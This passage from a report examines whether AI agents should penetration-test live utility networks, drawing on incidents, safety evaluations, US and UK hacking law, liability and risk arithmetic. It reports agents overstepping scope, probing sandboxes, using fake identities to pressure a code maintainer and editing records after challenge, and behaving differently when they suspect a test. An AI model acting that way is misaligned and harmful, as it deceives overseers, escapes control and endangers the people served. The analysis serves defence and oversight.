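In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public project on GitHub. It invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

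One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left, so the ten runs were not independent, and one agent's behavior may have raised the count in others. A utility that tests every month would need to remove everything an agent leaves behind before the next agent starts.

AISI discovered the problem on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run within an hour, but the unsanctioned actions had begun on July 25. The institute is now adding monitoring that can block an action during a run, and it requires a specific justification for internet access. It also checks that the intended route can solve each task, because in some runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution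 existed. Other agents took unsanctioned actions even though they had the instructions they needed.

People set the boundary badly here by granting the agents access without saying how they could use it. The strongest sign in any of these incidents that an agent knowingly overreached is that it edited a record after a challenge. But AISI cannot tell when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and an agent that thought the maintainer was a fictional character might also have edited the record.

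| Case | What people got wrong | Failure of the agent that the evidence best supports |
|---|---|---|
| Menu choice in the 40-tester experiment | A tester picked a forbidden target | False belief about authorization |
| Refusal followed by a forbidden test, same experiment | Nothing evident | Forgotten instructions |
| Mythos 5 at PyPI | Open connection; no stated scope | False belief held against strong evidence; possibly knowing overreach |
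| Opus 4.7 | Open connection; no stated scope; a fictional name close to a real one | False belief about authorization |
| Research model | Open connection; no stated scope; a target that shut down | False belief about authorization |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Open connection; no stated scope; a quit command that failed | False belief about authorization |
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | An unknown flaw in the barrier | Possibly knowing overreach |
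| OpenAI's agent at Medicare | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's test | Unrestricted internet access; some faulty prompts | Possibly knowing overreach |

Human error contributed to most of these cases, so an owner can prevent many of them by providing a correct scope and a solvable task. The table gives less evidence that agents forget their rules, partly because most of the agents in these incidents had received no clear rule.

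### Evidence that agents can stay within scope

No agent left the scope when Lin and colleagues tested ARTEMIS and other agents on a live university network. Their study is closer to a real penetration test than any of the incidents, since the agents had a stated scope, a solvable task and two people watching. But the study tested only a few agents, and even ten runs without a scope violation would be compatible with a true violation rate of 26% per run.

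Later Claude models also did better than Mythos 5 in two Anthropic simulations modeled on the incidents. In the first, the model could solve a capture-the-flag task only by going outside the stated scope, and the researchers counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outside system or deceiving a person. In the second, the model could not finish an ordinary programming task without probing the boundaries of its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it runs.

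| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The two newest models did worse on harmful actions than the older Opus 4.6, so progress has not been steady. Mythos 5 did unusually badly, and its successors returned to roughly the earlier level. However, attempts to leave the sandbox fell sharply.

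The most encouraging figures are Anthropic's, from November 2026. The company tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used passwords or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But Mythos 5.2 stated more often than other recent Claude models that it might be in a test, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

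XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behave better. One explanation is better training, and the other is that the models recognize when they are being tested. The improvement should carry over to a utility's network if it comes from training, but it might not if it depends on the models suspecting a test.

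Agents can also behave worse when they suspect that they are in a simulation. In Anthropic's simulated capture-the-flag task, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only in runs where they had correctly stated that the environment was simulated. A penetration test of a waterworks is a test on a real system, which an agent could easily mistake for a simulation. The agent's instructions should say that the pumps are real and that people are drinking the water.

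### Why these figures give no failure rate for utilities

The published rates differ widely because they measure different things. In Anthropic's first search, 6 of 141,006 runs (about 0.004%) had entered an outside system. In its simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Most runs in the search may have offered no route to an outside system and no reason to look for one. In the simulation, an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behavior, and the task had no permitted solution.

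In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, 75% of AI-assisted testers left the scope, but that rate would not carry over to a utility. The testers were trying to find as many weaknesses as possible in eight hours, and nobody had the separate job of stopping the agent. No technical limits blocked forbidden addresses, and a mistake could not hurt anyone because the network was isolated. A utility that blocks forbidden addresses and assigns someone to watch the agent should have fewer out-of-scope actions.

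Other features of a utility could raise the rate. Its network may have undocumented links to equipment suppliers, neighboring utilities and the company that hosts its website, and an agent could mistake their systems for permitted targets. The agent might also need more steps to get from the office network to the control network than it did in the experiment, which would give it more chances to lose track of its rules.

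The harm from each action would differ as well. Yu and colleagues counted a scan of a forbidden network as one out-of-scope action, and it had no consequences in their experiment. At the example utility, the same scan could stop PLC 2 and leave the chlorine pump running. An owner would therefore need to know both how likely an agent is to leave the scope and how likely doing so is to disrupt the service. None of these studies measured the two together on control equipment.

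A utility could estimate both on a replica, using its own written scope, its planned harness and the people who would supervise the real test. The replica should include tempting targets that are off limits, such as a copy of the payment website, because without them the test can't show whether the agent would stay within scope. The utility would have to repeat the runs for each new model version, since Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved very differently.

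## Who can authorize the test, and who answers for it?

A penetration test is lawful only if someone with authority over each tested computer has agreed to it. The example water utility controls most of its own machines, but an agent that starts on them could also reach equipment belonging to the utility's web host, its telecoms carrier or the next town. The utility cannot give permission to test that equipment.

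### "Without authorization" in US law

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), published by govinfo in *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*. A person commits a crime by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization", or exceeding authorized access, and obtaining information from it. The act covers any computer used in or affecting interstate commerce, which includes almost everything connected to the internet. A first offense normally carries up to one year in prison, but the maximum rises to five years if the offender acted for financial gain, which could apply to paid penetration testers.

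A tester who is allowed to enter a computer can still commit a crime under the act by deliberately damaging it without permission. The act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system, so a hung PLC would probably count. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison if the damage threatens public health or safety.

The act does not define "without authorization" or specify who can grant it. In 2021 the Supreme Court clarified part of this in the case of Nathan Van Buren, who had used a government database for personal reasons. Under what Lawfare calls a "gates-up-or-down" test, a person breaks the law by entering an area of a computer that is closed to them, but not by misusing an area that is open. The court did not decide whether the gate has to be a technical barrier, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer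 crime law*. If a utility's rules put PLC 2 off limits but no firewall or password protects it, lawyers could therefore argue over whether it counts as closed.

### How federal prosecutors apply the act

The Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, last updated in May 2022, sets out when federal prosecutors should bring charges. They will not charge someone with access without authorization if anyone with the authority to permit the access did so, or if the defendant did not know the facts that made it unauthorized. They should also decline to prosecute good-faith security research, which must be "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". A tester who let an agent send unrestricted commands to a chlorine controller would have trouble meeting that definition.

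Under the policy, federal prosecutors will treat a tester's permission as withdrawn once the owner clearly revokes it and the tester has received and understood the message. They will not argue that it expired automatically when a condition in a contract was met. Suppose the rules require the agent to stop if water pressure drops, and it runs for five minutes after a drop. The testing firm has broken its contract, but prosecutors would not treat those five minutes as hacking for that reason alone. If the utility then revokes permission by phone and the firm leaves the agent running, the firm has a much more serious problem.

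This protection has limits. The policy gives defendants no rights they can enforce in court, and it lists harm to critical infrastructure among the factors prosecutors should weigh. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that the policy has no effect on civil lawsuits under the act. The policy also does not bind state and county prosecutors, who enforce their own laws.

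### The UK act and its slow reform

In British law, access is unauthorized if a person is not entitled to control it and does not have consent from someone who is. Under section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, anyone who uses a computer to seek access that they know is unauthorized faces up to two years in prison. Section 3ZA covers knowingly unauthorized acts that cause or risk serious damage, including disruption to supplies of money, water or energy. The offender must have intended the damage or been reckless about it. The maximum sentence is 14 years, or life if the act risks serious illness or death. Both sections can apply to a tester abroad who attacks a computer in the UK.

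The act has no specific defense for good-faith research. Security minister Dan Jarvis said in December 2025 that the government was considering one, and in May 2026 the government announced it would update the act through a National Security Bill, according to CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King's Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act*. In August 2026 the official text of section 1 still showed no pending changes.

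The planned defense would cover only scans of internet-facing systems, according to people briefed on the proposals who are cited in Recorded Future News' *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a weakness, without confirming it. Only British nationals with a particular accreditation would qualify, and about 300 people hold it. Researchers would also have to do the work personally. The proposals did not address whether a test by an AI agent could meet that condition.

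A tester with valid consent would not need the defense, because the access would be authorized. The defense would matter most to a tester whose client lacked authority or whose agent strayed onto someone else's machine. As described in May, it would help neither of them much.

### The Iowa courthouse arrests

In 2019 Iowa's state court administrators hired Coalfire, a security company, to test their computers and buildings. Two of its employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, entered the Dallas County Courthouse after midnight on September 11 and set off the alarm. By their account in *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment* (DeMercurio and Wynn, 2026), they showed deputies a letter of authorization, a sergeant phoned one of the officials who had signed it, the official confirmed the job, and the deputies told them they could leave.

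Two minutes later the county sheriff arrived. He told them that the courthouse belonged to the county, not to the state courts, and had them arrested. They spent about 20 hours in jail on burglary charges. The county reduced the charges to trespass in October and dropped them before trial, according to Business Record's *Dallas County drops charges against pentesting employees testing courthouse security*.

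The Associated Press (2019) reported that a law firm hired by the courts found the contract ambiguous about whether testers could enter after business hours. The courts appeared to control security in courtrooms, judges' chambers and their other parts of the building, but their authority over the remaining areas was unclear. In the firm's view, the greatest problem was that nobody had considered the effect on the counties, which provide courthouse security. Information technology staff had made the contract. The chief justice then banned such break-ins and ordered that a lawyer review every testing contract and that the head of court administration personally approve each one.

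The testers sued the county and the sheriff, who agreed on January 21, 2026, to pay them $600,000. In *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, the testers' lawyer, Diaz (2026), calls the affair a "turf war" between the sheriff and the state courts. He adds that the courts, which had hired the testers, were immune from suit.

Because the county dropped the charges and then settled, no court decided who could authorize a test of that building. The letter and the phone call established that the courts had hired the two men, but did not resolve the sheriff's objection. Although the case concerned burglary and trespass rather than hacking, the same problem can arise in a computer test, because a client can only authorize testing of systems it has authority over.

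### Who must consent at the example utility

The utility's manager can sign for the office, buffer and control networks. Suppose the utility also depends on four other organizations:

| Organization | What it controls | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Web host | The servers behind the payment website, which other customers share | Written consent, or a published policy that permits the test |
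| Telecoms carrier | The modem and line that carry the water tower's level reading | Consent, or a rule that excludes both |
| Pump vendor | A support server, and a device it installed in the buffer network at 10.2.0.40 | Consent for both machines |
| Neighboring utility | A half share in the PLC that opens a valve between the two towns | A joint signature, and a contact who can be reached during the test |

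The vendor's device shows why a list of addresses is not enough. Its address falls inside the buffer network, so a scope that permits that whole network appears to include it. If the vendor owns the device, the utility may have no right to authorize a break-in. The device could also hold a saved login for the vendor's support server, which might connect to dozens of other waterworks. An agent that used that login to reach the server would leave the utility's systems without any warning that it had done so.

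The utility controls its remote access server, so it can probably let the agent use the vendor's account there. The contract with the vendor might still forbid it. The vendor's staff also need a warning, or they may report the login as a real attack.

One signature might be enough to avoid federal charges for testing the shared PLC, because prosecutors consider whether anyone with authority agreed. It would not prevent a dispute with the neighbor, whose customers could lose water if the valve closed. The neighbor's operators also need to know about the test so they can move the valve by hand.

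Collecting five permissions for one test may take weeks, and the usual alternative is a smaller test. If the carrier does not reply, the utility can exclude the modem and have the harness block the modem's address. XBOW sells such tests, and its *Legal Boundaries of AI Penetration Testing* advises owners to identify every connected service the agent could reach, as well as the systems they want tested. Whoever signs for the utility should have authority over the plant. In the Iowa case, the staff who arranged the test did not control the whole building. The chief operator should also review the plan before that person signs.

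### Does a contract for human testers cover an agent?

Strobes, another vendor, argues in *Best Practices for AI Penetration Testing* that a signed agreement with human testers does not automatically authorize an agent to take "any action it deems relevant". It recommends a separate list of what the agent may do. The opposing view is that an agent is only a tool, like a scanner, and that whoever runs it is responsible for its actions.

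The statutes support the tool view, under which a tester who sends an agent to break into a machine has broken into it. The CFAA defines a person as an individual, a company, a government body or another entity, and nothing in it suggests that software can commit an offense. The British act is clearer because it applies to someone who "causes a computer to perform any function", and its sections on damage treat causing an act the same as doing it.

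If a contract authorizes a firm to take certain actions and allows automated tools, it probably covers an agent taking those actions. A scan of a forbidden network is out of scope whether a person, an automated scanner or an agent runs it. Strobes is therefore right that a contract does not cover whatever an agent considers relevant, although the same is true of a human tester.

Contracts that rely on a particular person are difficult. Coalfire's rules of engagement in Iowa named the two employees who would do the work. If a contract names two testers and leaves risky steps to their judgment, the client can reasonably object that it never agreed to let a model decide. The contract would prevent this dispute if it included a few lines that name the model and harness, list the actions the agent may take alone, and make the firm responsible for all of those actions. The harness could then check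 those limits itself against a signed, machine-readable copy.

The tool view is least helpful when an agent goes out of scope without anyone knowing. Suppose the agent leaves the buffer network at 2:00 a.m. and hangs PLC 2 while its supervisor is asleep. The access was unauthorized, but the supervisor neither intended it nor knew about it, so he has probably not committed the main offenses in either country. That reasoning no longer holds if he wakes at 2:10, reads in the log that the agent is on the control network and lets it continue, because he then knows about the access.

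Criminal law could therefore give a careless firm a reason not to look into what its agent might do. Civil law gives it a reason to look, because a negligence claim depends on what a reasonable firm would have foreseen and prevented. A firm could hardly claim that an agent going out of scope was unforeseeable. Most of the AI-assisted testers in the experiment by Yu and colleagues left their scope, and XBOW cites an April 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 53% of organizations reported that AI agents exceeded their permissions at least occasionally.

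### Who pays for the damage?

Suppose the hung controller lets too much chlorine into the water and 30 customers fall ill. At least four organizations could be responsible: the utility, the testing firm, the harness maker and the model provider. Who is responsible would depend on the contracts and local law, but the cause of the mistake gives a rough guide.

| Cause | Who would probably bear most of the cost | Main obstacle to recovering it |
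|---|---|---|
| The utility listed the wrong addresses | The utility | A public utility may be partly immune from suit |
| The firm ran the agent without the agreed limits | The testing firm | The utility may have agreed not to hold the firm liable |
| The harness failed to block an address that it was set to block | The testing firm, which could then claim against the harness maker | The harness maker's contract may cap its liability |
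| The model ignored a clear instruction, and nothing else stopped it | The testing firm | The firm chose to rely on the instruction alone |

The sick customers would probably sue the utility first, because it supplied the water and has a legal duty to keep it safe. PTES recommends that the client promise not to hold testers liable for crashes, but that promise binds only the client. A customer or the neighboring town could still sue the testing firm.

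Claims against the software companies would be harder. The CFAA lets people sue over some violations, including those that threaten public health or safety, but rules out claims under the act for negligently designed software. Customers would have to sue under other laws, such as those on negligence or defective products. The firm's own claim would depend on its contract, and software companies commonly cap their liability to a customer at roughly the previous year's fees. The final stage of Forescout's attack on a controller cost only a few hundred dollars in model fees. Under such a cap, a firm with a similar bill could not recover the cost of an engineer's week at the plant.

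The testing firm is therefore likely to carry most of the risk that the utility does not. XBOW advises that the firm's contract with the client state who pays for out-of-scope actions, harm to third parties, exposed data and failed safety controls. The clause helps only if the company it names can pay, and a small testing firm could not pay for a town's medical bills without insurance.

The Cloud Security Alliance's advice to insure an agent's autonomous actions explicitly is sound, but it doesn't address a gap in coverage for physical injury that matters more at a waterworks than at an office. Cyber policies commonly cover lost data and interrupted business but exclude physical injury. General liability policies commonly cover injury but may exclude professional mistakes or events that begin with a computer. A firm with both policies could find that neither covers injuries from chlorine.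 Before the test, the utility should ask the firm's insurer to confirm in writing that the policy covers injury and property damage caused by an AI agent, including when the agent leaves its scope.

### What model providers allow

A testing firm also needs permission from the company whose model it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using their models to attack systems without the owner's consent, and their filters sometimes block authorized work too. In 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, and Anthropic introduced its Cyber Verification Program. Through these programs, security professionals who identify themselves and qualify can use the models for work that the filters might otherwise block.

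These programs verify who the customer is, but not who owns the target. A verified firm can still attack the vendor's device at 10.2.0.40 by mistake, and the provider cannot know that the vendor never agreed. Verification may help the provider more than the firm. Under the British act, it is an offense to supply a program believing it is likely to be used for hacking, and a provider that checks its customers has a better answer to that charge.

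The provider can also interrupt a test by suspending the firm's account or blocking the agent's next step with its filters. The agent then stops partway through its work, perhaps after creating an administrator account but before deleting it. The firm should get the provider's written approval for the planned work and have a person ready to undo the agent's changes without the model's help.

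## When should an AI agent be allowed on a live system?

An owner can reasonably let an AI agent test a live office network once the agent has done well on a replica. The case for testing a live control network is much weaker, because the owner can learn most of the same things from configuration files, recorded traffic or a spare controller. Specialists disagree about when to allow live testing, and several sell the kind of testing they recommend.

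### Four positions

Some would keep agents off live control equipment altogether. Mohannad AlRasan, a former consultant at the equipment manufacturer Schneider Electric, argues on the ISAGCA blog that testing live OT can harm people and property, and that testers should exploit weaknesses only in isolated zones. Government guidance is similarly cautious. CISA and its foreign partners, including the Australian Signals Directorate, issued *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, which covers language models and AI agents. According to Secure IoT Office's *CISA and Five Allies Tell You Not to Put LLMs in Safety-Critical* (2026), the agencies warn against relying mainly on language models for safety-critical decisions in OT. The guidance was written for plant operations, not penetration tests, but an agent that chooses which message to send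 to a chlorine controller is also making a safety-critical decision. The best argument for a ban is that nobody has measured how often agents disrupt live control equipment, and some of the damage, like that to Forescout's controller, is permanent.

Others would let an agent observe but not send anything. The agent receives a copy of the network traffic and looks for outdated firmware, unexpected connections or unencrypted passwords. AlRasan prefers passive ways of finding weaknesses in OT. *AI in the Breach*, by Dragos, which sells network monitoring, also recommends watching control networks closely, but to catch intruders rather than to test. If the equipment that copies the traffic can pass data in only one direction, the agent can't crash a controller. But it also can't prove that a weakness is real, so this is an inspection rather than a penetration test.

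Terra, which sells AI penetration tests, favors active testing under close supervision. Its *AI Pentesting Guardrails* describes agents that explore and run low-risk tests on their own but need a person's approval for anything that could interrupt a service or change data. Lin and colleagues supervised their agents even more closely on the university network. The argument for this position is that a live test finds what attackers would find, while a person handles the few decisions that could do serious harm. Terra's examples are a payment system and a patient portal, and they don't include physical equipment such as pumps or breakers.

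Horizon3 sells continuous autonomous testing on live systems because, it says, "production is where the hackers attack". Its customers include North Carolina's 26 electric cooperatives, which serve 2.5 million people. According to Horizon3's *Building Cyber Resilience Across a Distributed Network*, the cooperatives used to hire outside testers once a year. They now run Horizon3's NodeZero every month, on the same schedule as their software updates, and bring in outside testers every other year to check its results. Some of the smallest cooperatives have no dedicated IT staff and would otherwise have no regular tests. Horizon3 says the program covers both IT and OT, but the monthly tests it describes are of IT.

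NodeZero also works differently from the agents in the experiments. Horizon3 says that generative AI never creates or runs its exploits, and that the company tests every attack step in advance. A language model may suggest what to try when the product gets stuck. A good safety record for NodeZero is therefore little evidence that an agent writing its own commands would be safe.

### The main argument for live testing

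The argument has three premises:

- Attackers already use AI against utilities.
- A replica lacks some of the mistakes that exist on the live network.
- Small utilities cannot afford people to look for those mistakes.

The conclusion is that an owner should let an AI agent look for vulnerabilities on the live system before an attacker does. Each premise is at least partly true, but how well it supports the conclusion depends on the network.

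### Attackers already use AI

In January 2026, an unknown attacker got into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. The intrusion was part of a larger campaign against Mexican government organizations. Gambit Security, which recovered the attacker's files, asked Dragos to examine those related to the utility. Dragos analyzed more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. The attacker used Claude to plan the intrusion and write and deploy the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to analyze the data.

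The attacker asked Claude to explore the office network and had shown no interest in industrial equipment. Claude found a server that passed data between the control systems and the office, and identified it as a valuable target without any briefing on industrial systems. The server's login page asked only for a password. Claude studied the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of default passwords and guesses specific to the utility, and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos saw no evidence that the attacker got into the control systems.

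The attacker mainly gained speed and direction. Claude identified the route toward the control systems within hours, which usually takes a person much longer. Dragos has not seen attackers use AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously, and it found no new kind of attack on industrial equipment in this case.

*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026, advisory AA26-231A) describes a more direct threat. Attackers search public databases of internet-connected devices for Siemens controllers that are exposed or poorly protected. They then use AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, that can read and change a controller's memory. The agencies believe the attackers are mostly studying their targets and preparing to disrupt them later. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that hackers had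 already affected water pressure in some towns, where officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution.

The premise is therefore true, but the attackers in both cases relied on familiar weaknesses. The agencies tell owners to list their controllers, disconnect them from the internet, install updates, and turn on passwords and write protection, all of which owners can do without a penetration test. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* repeats a warning from US intelligence officials that far too many water utilities have outdated software, poor passwords and control systems exposed to the internet. If the example utility already knows that PLC 2 is reachable from the internet, it learns almost nothing when an agent breaks in that way.

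A test becomes more useful when the owner has too many known weaknesses to fix at once. Forescout recommends ranking them by how easily an attacker could reach and exploit them and by their effect on the physical process. A utility with forty weaknesses and money to fix five could have an agent work out which ones lead from the billing office toward the PLCs. The agent could do most of this work on the office network or on paper.

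Live testing can also help a real attacker hide. The agencies advise owners to watch for controller traffic outside working hours, scans that move from one address to the next, and connections from unfamiliar computers. An authorized agent would set off the same alarms. Operators therefore need to know the agent's address and schedule, or they may dismiss a real intrusion as part of the test.

### What a replica misses

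Engineers build a replica from an organization's records, so it contains only what somebody recorded. Suppose a contractor connected a cellular modem to PLC 1 last year and told nobody. The replica would lack the modem, so an agent could attack it for months without finding the most dangerous route into the plant. The agencies point out that owners who rely on outside contractors may not realize that their controllers are exposed. Terra adds that a test on an inaccurate copy can miss important weaknesses and report others that don't exist on the live system.

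But an owner can find many of these differences and correct them in the replica without attacking anything. An engineer could find the modem by opening the control cabinet. The utility could look up its own addresses in the databases that the attackers search and copy the current firewall settings into the replica.

Some things still have to be tested on the live system, such as whether a former employee's password still works, whether the firewall blocks what it is configured to block, and whether anyone notices an intruder. Nearly all of them concern the office and buffer networks. How a controller responds to a strange message depends on its hardware and firmware, so testers can use a spare of the same model to find out.

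Terra also sees value in testing a replica first. The live run then confirms that a fix worked, which usually takes far fewer actions than the original search.

### The cost of human testers

*The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) reports that about 45,000 US water systems serve 3,300 people or fewer, and that about 80% of all US water systems lack basic protections. Few systems that small could pay for a team of human testers every year.

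An agent's fee is only part of the cost of a safe test. The better configuration of ARTEMIS cost almost as much per hour as a professional, and a test near control equipment also needs a supervisor, a replica and an operator ready to take over by hand. A utility that leaves these out saves money by accepting more risk.

Tests and repairs compete for the same budget. *Securing the Future of Water* (2025), a water-sector task force's recommendations, describes upgrades to old control systems as often out of reach for utilities with fewer resources. Suppose the example utility has $30,000 to spend, a supervised test costs $10,000 and a new firewall costs $25,000, so it can't afford both. If the utility already knows that its old firewall lets traffic through to the control network, it should buy the new one.

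Small utilities have other ways to get help. Project Watershed 250 is free for participating utilities in Texas. Utilities could also pool their money, much as the North Carolina cooperatives share one testing program. Twenty towns with the same controllers could share a replica and one person who knows how to supervise an agent.

The argument works well for office networks, where an agent can find real mistakes and a crash is usually easy to repair. It is weaker for controllers, because the owner nearly always has a safer way to get the same information.

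### How small risks add up

An agent can take thousands of actions in a day, so even a very small risk per action matters. As an example with invented numbers, suppose each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disrupting a device, independent of the other actions. The chance that 5,000 actions all do no harm is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.61, so the chance of at least one disruption is about 39%. In general, the chance of at least one disruption in *n* actions with a risk *p* each is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

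An agent that runs one command every five seconds would take 5,000 actions in just under seven hours. The owner can reduce the risk in several ways:

| Plan | Actions on live devices | Risk per action | Chance of at least one disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 39% |
| Fewer actions | 500 | 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
| Safer actions | 5,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 5% |
| 4,800 actions on a replica, the rest live | 200 | 1 in 10,000 | 2% |
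| Original, every month for a year | 60,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% |
| 200 live actions, every month for a year | 2,400 | 1 in 10,000 | 21% |

The last two rows show a problem with continuous testing of control equipment. A risk that looks acceptable for one test can become large over a year of repeated tests, and a vendor that reports only the risk per test would hide this.

Whether a 2% risk of accidental disruption is worth taking depends on how much harm the test prevents. Suppose the utility has a 2% chance of a damaging attack each year, and fixing the flaws the agent finds would lower that chance by half a percentage point. Counting only the first year, the test is worthwhile only if an attack would do more than four times as much harm as a disruption. An attack might be that harmful, because an attacker can choose the worst moment and keep going. If the utility doesn't fix the flaws,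 it takes the 2% risk of disruption without lowering the chance of an attack.

The owner also needs evidence of how likely each action is to cause a disruption. If an agent took about 30,000 actions of the same kind on a replica without a disruption, the owner could say with 95% confidence that the risk per action was no higher than 1 in 10,000. At one command every five seconds, that would take less than two days. The estimate applies to the live system only if its devices respond like the ones on the replica.

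### When the risks are not independent

The 39% figure assumes that the actions fail independently, but in a real network many failures share a cause. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the network contains a faulty type of relay. If it does, each action has a 1% chance of hanging a relay, and if it doesn't, no action does any harm. The average risk per action is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance of at least one disruption in 5,000 actions falls to about 1%.

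However, if the faulty relay is present and engineers keep restarting it, the agent will cause about 50 disruptions. Cutting the test to 500 actions barely changes the 1% chance of hitting the fault, because 500 actions will almost certainly hit it if it exists. Checking the equipment list for that relay, or attacking one on the replica first, would help far more.

Some actions are also dangerous only in combination. The relay that Helms and colleagues tested failed reliably only when they scanned two ports one after the other, so an owner who added up the separately measured risks of each scan would have got the wrong answer. Speed matters too, because a controller may safely handle a thousand messages spread over a day but not within a second. Lin and colleagues note that large scans can degrade a service much as an attack meant to overload it would.

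One failure can cause others, as when a breaker opens and overloads a second line. The formula gives the chance that something goes wrong, and the owner has to work out separately how far a failure could spread.

Beyond the basic tier, OWASP's *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* requires a platform to keep a running risk score that falls over time, and recommends that it prevent failures from spreading between connected systems. A falling score makes sense for traffic, because a controller can recover between bursts, but less sense for actions that might destroy a device, since waiting an hour does not make the next one safer.

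### An entry test

Before each live run, the owner should be able to answer four questions. They follow from the weaknesses in the argument for live testing and from how the risk accumulates.

Before allowing an agent on a live system, the owner should write down the specific question the run is meant to answer, such as "Can a billing clerk's account reach the remote access server?" If a replica, a settings file, a copy of the traffic or a spare device can answer it, a live run adds risk for no benefit.

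**Is manual operation ready?** Staff should have run the process by hand recently and be able to keep doing so for as long as it would take to replace failed equipment. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, cites a SANS survey in which just 15% of respondents thought their organization could keep up full manual operation for more than two days. If a new PLC 2 would take four days to arrive, the example utility needs enough trained people to dose chlorine by hand for all four days. Buying a spare in advance might cut that to an afternoon. A bank needs an equivalent, such as a way to hold and reconcile payments while a system is down.

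**Can the owner fix the findings?** Someone should have the time, money and authority to act on the report, and should already have dealt with the serious findings from the last one. If a weakness in an old controller has no patch, the owner can often still block access to the controller.

**How did this exact version perform on the replica?** The version means the model, harness, tools and written instructions together. The replica should include off-limits targets, such as a copy of the payment website.

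A failed answer keeps the agent on the replica. The questions lead to different decisions for two tests that the example utility might consider:

| Question | Attack the remote access server from the office network | Write a value to PLC 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What could only a live run reveal? | Whether old passwords work and the firewall blocks what it should | Very little, because a spare PLC with the same program would respond the same way |
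| Is manual operation ready? | Yes; engineers can drive to the plant if remote access fails | Only if staff can dose chlorine by hand until a replacement is running |
| Can the utility fix the findings? | Yes, by changing passwords and firewall rules | Partly; it may need a new controller |
| How did this version do on the replica? | No disruptions or out-of-scope actions | It once restarted the PLC |
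| Decision | Go ahead, with a supervisor | Use the spare |

An agent can also test a controller during a planned maintenance outage. While the pumps are off and the chlorine supply is closed, it can test the real PLC with its real settings, and a hang would not affect anyone's water. The test could still destroy the device, so the utility should have a spare before the test starts.

### From the replica to the control network

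The owner can give an agent access to live networks in stages, requiring more evidence where a mistake would do more harm. Passing the entry test for one network doesn't qualify the agent for the next. The numbers of replica runs below are a proposal. If the agent completes 30, 100 or 300 runs without causing a disruption or acting out of scope, the true rate of runs with either problem is unlikely to exceed about 10%, 3% or 1%, respectively.

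| Network | What the agent may do | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Replica | Everything, including writing values and restarting devices | Proof that the replica has no connection to the live network |
| Live office network | Search for weaknesses and exploit them at a limited speed | 30 clean runs on the replica; backups that staff have successfully restored |
| Live buffer network | Test one named route, with a person watching | 100 clean runs on the replica; several clean tests of the office network; proof that the agent cannot reach the control network |
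| Live control network | Read copied traffic; send a few valid read requests to named devices, one at a time | 300 clean runs on a replica with real controllers; a clean record on the buffer network; a recent rehearsal of manual operation |

The agent has less freedom at each step after the replica. OWASP's *APTS*, the overview of the same standard, lists four levels of autonomy, from assisted to autonomous. At the lowest level, a person chooses each target and technique, and the platform runs one technique at a time. At the highest, the platform can manage a campaign against several targets without intervention. A high level may suit the office network, where Horizon3's monthly tests are a reasonable model. On the control network, the evidence can justify only the lowest level, and the agent should not be allowed to write values to a live controller at any level.

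The buffer network needs extra caution even though its computers are ordinary. A server there might crash without affecting the water, but it may also have open connections to the PLCs. If it does, an agent that takes it over can reach the control network in one more step. At the example utility, engineers could unplug the cable between the remote access server and the control network during the test. They would lose remote access for an afternoon, but the agent could still show whether an intruder can reach the server.

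Some events should send an agent back to the replica from any live network:

- The vendor changes the model, the harness or the tools.
- The agent takes an out-of-scope action, even a harmless one.
- A device hangs, restarts or reports late, and nobody can explain why.
- The owner installs a new type of controller or finds one that the replica lacks.

OWASP requires platforms beyond the basic tier to repeat their safety tests after an update, track changes to the AI model and tell customers about updates that affect its behavior. After an incident, the people in charge must investigate and adjust the agent's level of autonomy. Any change in that level requires a new authorization.

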